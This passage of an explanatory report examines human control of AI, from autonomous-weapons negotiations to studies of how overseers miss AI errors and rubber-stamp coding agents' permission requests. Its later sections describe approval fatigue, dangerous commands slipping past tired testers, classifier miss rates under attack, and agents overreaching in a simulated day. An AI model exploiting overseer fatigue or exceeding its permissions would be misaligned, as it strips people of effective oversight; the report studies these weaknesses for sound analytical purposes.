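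In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof describes the work that comes before such a flight. Under NATO's procedure, a commander sets the objectives, and analysts then develop possible targets and check that they are lawful. Planners match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians, with advice from lawyers. A commander then decides which targets to attack, and a crew plans and flies the mission. Afterwards, others assess the results. All these people share control, so a rule that covers only the last operator misdescribes how armed forces work. It may also miss the stages where software has most influence, such as when intelligence analysts select targets.

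Ekelhof is right about the guided bomb, but the comparison with autonomous weapons is less reassuring than it may seem. The bomb flies to coordinates that people chose, so the pilot relies on their judgement about a particular building. Before a Harpy-type weapon takes off, the same staff can approve only a description of a target, such as the signal of a certain radar. In comments on a draft text, Article 36 (2024) quoted a passage saying that the user of a generalised "target profile" does not choose the specific target and may not know it. Careful planning can make up for some of this, as Mark Roorda argued, but only if it limits what the weapon may encounter. Spreading control over many people also makes the tracing condition harder to meet.

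### The limits the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and to develop the law of war, has since 2021 recommended limits of this kind. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are too unpredictable, and those that target people. For the remaining weapons it asks for limits on:

- the types of target;
- how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale;
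- the situations in which armed forces use it, for example only where there are no civilians.

It also wants people to supervise the weapon and to be able to intervene and switch it off in time. Supervision cannot replace the limits, because a commander's judgement goes out of date. A road that was empty when she launched the weapon may be full of refugees three hours later, and an operator watching several weapons may not notice. A short mission over a small area leaves less time and space for such changes.

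The limit on targets follows similar reasoning. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but the troops may have left by the time the weapon strikes. A military radar is much less likely to stop being a lawful target in that time.

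The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons. Russia, by contrast, sees no convincing case for new prohibitions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. The ICRC's argument is strongest for a weapon sent out to search on its own, because no plan can specify in advance when a person will surrender.

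### What the experts agreed in September 2026

From 2024 to 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair revised after each round. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The wording combined the campaigners' "control" with the American "judgment" and "appropriate". Article 36 (2025) welcomed that this version both required control to be kept and prohibited weapons that lack it.

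A year later the prohibition had gone. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, provided that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law. It listed measures that states "should" take:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself.
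- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing the parameters of its mission without human intervention.
- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The draft includes much of the Red Cross's list, but it uses "should", which is weaker than "must". In January 2026, Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, and added that the exact term mattered less than the ban (*Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2026). By the summer, the draft no longer restricted targets to those that are military by nature, and the ICRC asked the experts to restore that restriction.

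The current text is the final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair summarised it at a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and a specification of how people exercise them. In this wording, "human" describes only the judgment, whereas in the December draft's "human judgement and control" it could describe both. Austria said at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

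The report also describes the weapons it covers as systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that this could extend to a network of sensors, software and launchers, in which one device may spot a target, another confirm it and a third fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can be sure in advance which devices make up the weapon. Ekelhof found that human control is spread over many people. If the weapon is also spread over many machines, it is even harder to work out whose judgement governed a particular attack.

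The description may also leave out a case that worried Article 36 from the start: a weapon that cannot fire until an operator clicks, even if the operator gives the click little thought. Such a weapon needs human intervention, so on a literal reading the description adopted in September does not cover it. A 2024 draft had included weapons that require only "nominal human input" after activation, but the December 2025 draft had no such clause.

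Some governments agreed to the control requirement but interpreted it in their own way. Hours before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important for complying with the law but that each state should decide its form. Austria wanted a treaty to avoid many different national interpretations. The phrase spread in 2013 partly because it was vague, and that vagueness now lets a government accept the requirement without changing its current practice.

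### Two more years of talks

Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 a year later. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 called on the CCW's members to complete the text "with a view to future negotiations". Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 open negotiations on rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted the negotiations to start that year.

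The Geneva conference ended on 21 November with a pledge of further talks to develop new rules within two years, but the pledge leaves open whether those rules will be legally binding (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Reuters). About 100 countries had backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Stop Killer Robots gives a similar figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports the same outcome and says governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

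The Swiss chair of the conference called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament, while a diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters it was disappointing but "could have been much worse". Governments now have an agreed text to work from, which they lacked in 2013. But the CCW decides by consensus among 128 states, so any one of them can still block a binding rule in 2028.

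Some observers and former military officers therefore want states to be prepared to leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere. Supportive governments did this to conclude the treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could include the Red Cross's limits in full, because opponents would have no veto. However, it would bind only the states that joined, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined either of the earlier treaties. Russia has said that discussing autonomous weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive.

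## Do people in the loop catch the machine's mistakes?

People catch some of a machine's mistakes, but they miss others and overturn some correct answers. In experiments since 2020, people have usually performed better with AI than without it. On average, however, a person and an AI together have done worse than the better of the two alone, so adding a person can make a good system less accurate.

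### The arithmetic of checking

The effect of an overseer on yes-or-no decisions depends on three numbers. The AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The overseer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers, and she overturns a share *f* of its right ones. The errors she misses make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and the errors she introduces make up (1 − e)f, so:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Some made-up figures for the loan officer show how this can go wrong. Suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 files wrong, and she corrects 40% of its errors but overturns 4% of its right answers. She fixes 20 errors and misses 30, and she adds 38 by overturning some of the 950 right answers. The bank ends up with 68 errors, compared with 50 if it had used the software alone.

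She breaks even when she introduces exactly as many errors as she removes, which means that (1 − e)f = ec. Solving for *f* gives:

f = ec / (1 − e)

With these figures the result is 0.05 × 0.40 / 0.95, or about 2.1%. She could wrongly overturn 20 of the 950 right answers without doing harm overall, but overturning 38 would do more harm than good.

The more accurate the software, the fewer wrong overrides the officer can make before she does more harm than good. If it erred in only 1% of files and she still caught 40% of the errors, she would increase total errors by wrongly overriding more than 0.4% of its correct decisions. At her original rates, she reduces errors whenever the software is wrong in more than about 9% of files. If a faulty update made it wrong half the time, she would cut the error rate from 50% to 32%. So an overseer who slightly increases errors while a system works well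 can still prevent many when it breaks down.

The formula counts all errors equally, although a wrongful refusal and a bad loan do different kinds of damage. In the first example the officer removes 20 errors and adds 38, so her work is worthwhile only if the average error she removes does more than 1.9 times as much harm as the average error she adds. An officer who approves every machine decision has *c* and *f* of zero and does not change the error rate.

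### When the advice is wrong

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice that a system is breaking down. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, but had set its recommendations by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound also did not match the recording, which was a further clue to the malfunction.

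The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they corrected 58% of the AI's errors, when they could have corrected 50% by guessing. In the first block, they had the opposite problem of rejecting correct recommendations. The AI was wrong about one recording in ten, but the participants misclassified 18.5%. Even if they had all missed the AI's single error, they must have rejected more than 9% of its correct answers.

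In the other three blocks, the participants did better than the failing AI but worse than unaided physicians. Half the participants had to record a judgement before they saw the recommendation, and the accuracy of those first judgements did not fall significantly. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes.

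Experience helps people catch the machine's mistakes, as an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%.

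The scale has more than two categories, but the formula can still be used with these results if *c* counts only the errors that readers replaced with the right rating. The simulated AI was wrong in 30% of the 40 cases.

| Readers | Share of wrong suggestions corrected (c) | Share of right suggestions overturned (f) | Break-even f | Final error rate (AI alone: 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 8.5% | 38% |
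| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 10.6% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 19.5% | 29% |

All three groups overrode correct suggestions at similar rates. The very experienced readers did better mainly because they corrected more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced readers. Even so, they improved on this rather poor AI by only about one percentage point.

Training in AI did not protect physicians from its mistakes in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, which Qazi and colleagues described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers offered one group recommendations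 without errors and the other group recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the six cases.

Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. Because half of the second group's cases contained no planted errors, the effect on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

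Doctors sometimes accept an AI's judgement even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which an AI divided patients with an invented disease into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those less sensitive. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients. They made the same mistake in the second experiment, where patients recovered just as often without the treatment. Lay people in an earlier study had done no worse than the doctors.

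*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes a chest X-ray study in which wrong advice misled physicians whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a fellow radiologist. Physicians with less experience of reading X-rays were more susceptible. Replacing the AI with a human adviser would therefore not have removed the need to check the advice well.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

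One proposed remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is one of several cognitive forcing techniques, which interrupt quick acceptance and make people think about the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such techniques with ordinary AI explanations and found that forcing can reduce over-reliance. They also expected people to like an interface less if it made them think harder.

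Schlicker and colleagues used their failing heart-sound system to test whether people do better when they answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Half of the participants heard the recording and answered, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, 52% of the final answers were right among those who answered first and 65% among those who saw the recommendation first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

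The participants who decided first gave up correct answers after the AI disagreed with them. As the AI deteriorated, their first judgements about murmurs remained about as accurate as before, but their confidence in those judgements fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did.

The experiment had 24 people in each group and ten recordings in the decisive block, so it does not show that deciding first is harmful in general. But its result fits with a review of 52 clinical studies. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians benefited more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together. Asking for an independent judgement may still have other uses, such as keeping diagnostic skills in practice, but it can't be relied on to make people keep to that judgement when the machine disagrees.

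### Recommendations that discriminate

Overseers are also meant to stop unfair decisions, and checking for accuracy may not help them do so. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

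The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would perform well as an employee or borrower. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

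Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicants performed well. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. The instructions for the last group included a warning that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair models, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic models, they discriminated against women and Italians, so the bias in the recommendations had passed into their decisions despite the warning.

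Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following either kind of model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as aversion to algorithms, the opposite of automation bias. The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and these overrides did not cancel out its discrimination. An organisation therefore can't assume that staff who reject many recommendations are rejecting the right ones.

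Discrimination is also hard to spot in a single decision. Choosing a man over a woman in one pair may be reasonable, and the bias shows only across many pairs. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so an overseer who notices a biased pattern may not act on it.

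### Are the two together better than either alone?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. To compare different tasks, they expressed results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

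Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone in the same experiment, by a small but statistically significant 0.23. A company can therefore truthfully advertise that its AI improves its employees' decisions, even when the AI alone would decide more accurately.

The average hides an important division. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over people alone. Where the AI was better, adding people led to a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate this:

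- Classifying pictures of birds: the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%.
- Detecting fake hotel reviews: the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%.

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference came from the people. According to the formula, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to reach 90% on the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations usually automate a task once the software is better at it than their staff, which is when a human check is most likely to reduce accuracy.

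Later work has mostly confirmed the loss. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the original team of Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier one. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. The loss shrank to 0.20 when the team excluded outlying experiments, but remained significant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. That might have meant that people were learning to work with AI, but the update suggests otherwise.

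AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data for the update, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent built on a different company's model found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. The greater uncertainty comes from the studies themselves, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. Most research on human-AI collaboration therefore can't show whether the human improved on the machine.

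In medicine, Liu and colleagues similarly found that AI can help clinicians perform better, but that the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025, most of which reported benefits from teaming. These findings are compatible because a team can do better than the clinician and still do worse than the AI.

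In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, but their diagnostic reasoning did not improve significantly. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (September 2026) used a more realistic simulation, in which an AI made suggestions while the physician was talking to the patient. The researchers concluded that the value of such help may depend on how it fits into the physician's reasoning during the consultation, as well as on how capable the model is.

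Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a JAMA essay in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors expect that physicians who check a consistently superior AI will make its results worse. They also expect that AI could be ready to work autonomously in some clinical tasks by 2030. Two of the four have business interests in medical AI. The four concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and that physicians still match or beat AI at some tasks, such as recognising cases with atypical features. According to epocrates, they treat radiology as an exception where collaboration works best, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

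In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a study of 227 radiologists. The AI distinguished healthy from diseased chests better than 78% of them, but on average they became no more accurate when they could see its output, because they gave it too little weight. In the formula's terms, they had a high *f*. The mammogram readers also had a high *f*, but most of them had a low *c* as well, so advice to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would have fixed only one of the two problems.

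### Where human review helps

Human reviewers are most likely to catch an AI's mistakes when they know something the AI does not. If the bank's software confuses an applicant with a bankrupt namesake, for example, an officer can discover the mistake with a short phone call to the applicant. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed likewise saw their value in being able to assess a candidate's particular situation. In the study's experiment, however, the professionals saw only the same few characteristics as the AI.

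An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues that regulators should require tests of human oversight, and it gives examples of oversight that worked. Child-welfare staff corrected an algorithm's mistaken recommendations, operators took over when their autonomous cars were heading into danger, and millions of users noticed factual errors in chatbots' answers. These cases show that people can catch errors, but not how many errors got through.

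People also seem to add more when they help to produce something than when they choose between fixed options. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did worse on decisions than the better of the two alone (an effect size of −0.27), but did better on tasks such as writing text or making images (0.19). The gain rested on only 34 results and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. It arose perhaps because creative work divides naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. Clinical reports may benefit in the same way. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* lists a study in which radiologists using AI drafts of chest X-ray reports worked faster and missed fewer abnormalities, with no loss of overall quality.

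Dividing the work may also help with decisions. In the 2026 update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison does not establish the cause. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the X-rays it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. There would no longer be a human in the loop for every case, so this approach would depend on the AI being right when it is confident.

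Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments have been unfair to people. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that a typical participant judged 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without being told the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with this feedback, which people need in order to learn when to trust an AI.

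When participants had explanations of the AI's output but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.3, but the uncertainty range included no gain. These results come from different studies, none of which varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

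Some evidence suggests that feedback does not always help. The Parliament Magazine's contributors report that in their own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The doctors judging a useless treatment could see whether their patients recovered, but they still believed the AI's classification. Feedback is a promising remedy, but it seems to work only if people can connect the outcomes they see with the quality of the advice.

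### From the laboratory to the workplace

Laboratory tasks may make overseers look worse than they are. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment could not examine a patient, check vital signs or ask a colleague. Schlicker and colleagues also lowered the AI's reliability quickly and in a fixed order, so part of the fall in accuracy could have come from the order. The 2024 meta-analysis could include only tasks that a person and an AI can each do alone, so it leaves out work that needs both.

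In other ways, errors are easier to catch in the laboratory than in the workplace. Participants have a single task and know that their answers matter for it, while a loan officer has a queue, interruptions and a manager who wants the queue cleared. Experimenters also plant many errors to have enough to measure, whereas an overseer in ordinary use may go days without seeing one. The mammogram readers saw a wrong suggestion in 30% of the later cases, and in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half of one group's cases contained planted errors.

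Many of these experiments also used AI that is now out of date. Goh and colleagues used GPT-4 and Qazi and colleagues used GPT-4o, and newer models make fewer mistakes on such cases. For a fixed *c*, the lower the model's error rate, the fewer wrong overrides an overseer can make before the check reduces accuracy. Results from older models may therefore understate how often a human check now reduces accuracy. They also provide little evidence of how easily people will spot the mistakes that remain, which may be of a different kind.

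An organisation will also find it hard to measure its own overseers' rates, because it needs to know the right answers. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repay their loans, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have done so. If a loan officer overturns a refusal, the bank can later see whether she was right, but if she confirms a wrong refusal, the error never appears in the statistics. Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases with known answers, but a participant usually judges a few dozen of them in one sitting, whereas an overseer at work has to keep checking for months or years.

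## Why does supervision by one person wear down, and can design prevent it?

An overseer who checks a reliable system for months sees few errors, gets used to agreeing with it and loses practice in the work it has taken over. Psychologists described this decline in process plants and cockpits more than forty years ago. AI agents add to the problem because they send one person more approval requests than she can read. Some design changes seem to help, but the clearest measured gain so far came from handing most of the approvals to other software.

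### How a careful checker gets worse

A supervisor's attention declines first. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cited laboratory studies of vigilance which found that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making the person keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

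Automation bias grows as the system gets better. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that when software is nearly always right, it is reasonable to pay attention to something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this habit becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness. Each time the loan officer confirms a file without reading it and it turns out fine, she has another reason not to read the next one.

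She also loses track of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noticed that operators who ran a plant by hand came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They needed time to build up a mental picture of the plant, made up of predictions and decisions about it. Someone who has only been monitoring does not have this picture, and in an emergency she has no time to form it.

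Skill fades more slowly. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Knowledge fades too, since people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills. A bank faces the same problem if it hires its loan officers after the software arrives.

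The evidence that AI causes this kind of deskilling is less direct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies linking AI use to weaker critical thinking, and one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. We cannot infer from brain activity during essay writing whether those people would later miss more errors.

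### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge used "irony" for a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect. Her main argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails.
2. The operator has to take over when something is already wrong, so she needs more skill than usual and a good grasp of the current situation.
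3. People gain and keep that skill and that grasp by running the process themselves.
4. Automation stops them from running it.

Therefore automation gives the operator a task that only somebody still running the process could do well.

The fourth premise is a matter of degree. If alarms go off all day, the operator gets plenty of practice. The problem is worst in systems that rarely fail, and Bainbridge concluded that these may need the greatest investment in training.

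A second argument is that monitoring alone can be, in Bainbridge's words, "an impossible task". A computer can apply fully specified rules faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following the rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for rejecting any of them.

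That conclusion is too strong for work that is easier to check than to do. A programmer who could not write a sorting routine as fast as an AI can still run the AI's routine and see whether the list is in order. The conclusion also fails where the person has information the system lacks. It holds best where the only evidence for a decision is the system's own account of it.

### What AI agents add

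A coding agent writes and changes software for its user. It also runs commands, reads files, installs packages and contacts other services, and it may stop to ask permission. Reviewing the finished code is not enough, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace there.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing such agents damages the abilities needed to oversee them. One reason is that an agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and messages to other agents faster than anyone can read them. People therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code that passes its tests is correct.

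Repetition also wears supervision down. A user who has approved the last forty requests tends to stop looking at what she approves, which is known as approval fatigue. An agent's overseer is usually also its user. The loan officer's job is to check the bank's software, but a developer who uses an agent wants her program finished, and each request delays it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes one developer's complaint that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

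Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI companies use people's approvals as a sign that a model did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful checking even rarer. The risk is plausible, but they do not show that it has happened.

### How often people approve without looking

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step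 to watching and stepping in, which in the terms used earlier is a move from in the loop to on the loop.

That reading is reasonable, but not every interruption catches a mistake. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also supervised harder work less closely. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

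Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. To test whether users were careless, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

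The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of that fall may be because the people who got through 50 requests were quick to click from the start. An automated classifier, a second AI system that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

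The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care when their own files are at stake. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands each check caught, not how many harmless ones it would have blocked. People must block few harmless commands, since users reject only 3% of requests in ordinary use.

Surveys by independent researchers suggest the same. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over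 time. Neither sample was representative, and people may be reluctant to admit carelessness.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

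### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues hold that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four of their conditions.

| Condition | Definition | A developer approving a coding agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | She can refuse a command, but not one that runs under a permission she gave last month |
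| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation she is deciding on | She sees the command, but perhaps not why the agent chose it or what else it will change |
| Self-control | She can choose any available course of action and carry it through | By the fiftieth request her attention has drifted |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce risk, with due regard to other interests | She also wants the task finished, and a refusal costs her time |

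A permission prompt meets the first condition but does little to meet the others. It can even undermine the user's self-control, because frequent prompts tire her. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet for a user who oversees her own agent. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar role conflict in a manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfair selection. Making people answerable for their decisions can also backfire, because an overseer who has to file a report each time she overrules the system may stop overruling it.

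According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. If so, a developer who could not have understood a command, or was no longer able to concentrate, was not responsible at that moment for approving it. She might still be responsible because of an earlier choice, such as carrying on when she knew she had stopped reading. In that case, whoever designed a tool that interrupts her a hundred times a day would share the responsibility.

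The definitions are deliberately vague because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing an admissions system require different amounts of knowledge and power. Like the four properties of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, the conditions help identify what is missing from an overseer's job but do not specify how much is enough.

### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

The usual remedies can themselves be ironic in Bainbridge's sense. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea to training, procedures, design and automation, the methods human factors engineers mainly rely on.

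Anthropic chose automation as the remedy. In August 2026 it made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. The classifier lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user starts receiving approval requests again. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements.

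Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The experiment with the testers is stronger evidence that the classifier is better than a tired person at spotting obviously dangerous commands.

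Bainbridge's question about alarms applies to the classifier too, because somebody has to notice when it is wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Those who follow this advice will review the most dangerous actions with less recent practice at reviewing.

Letting users write rules in advance has worked less well. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The rules participants wrote blocked less overreach by the agent than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up.

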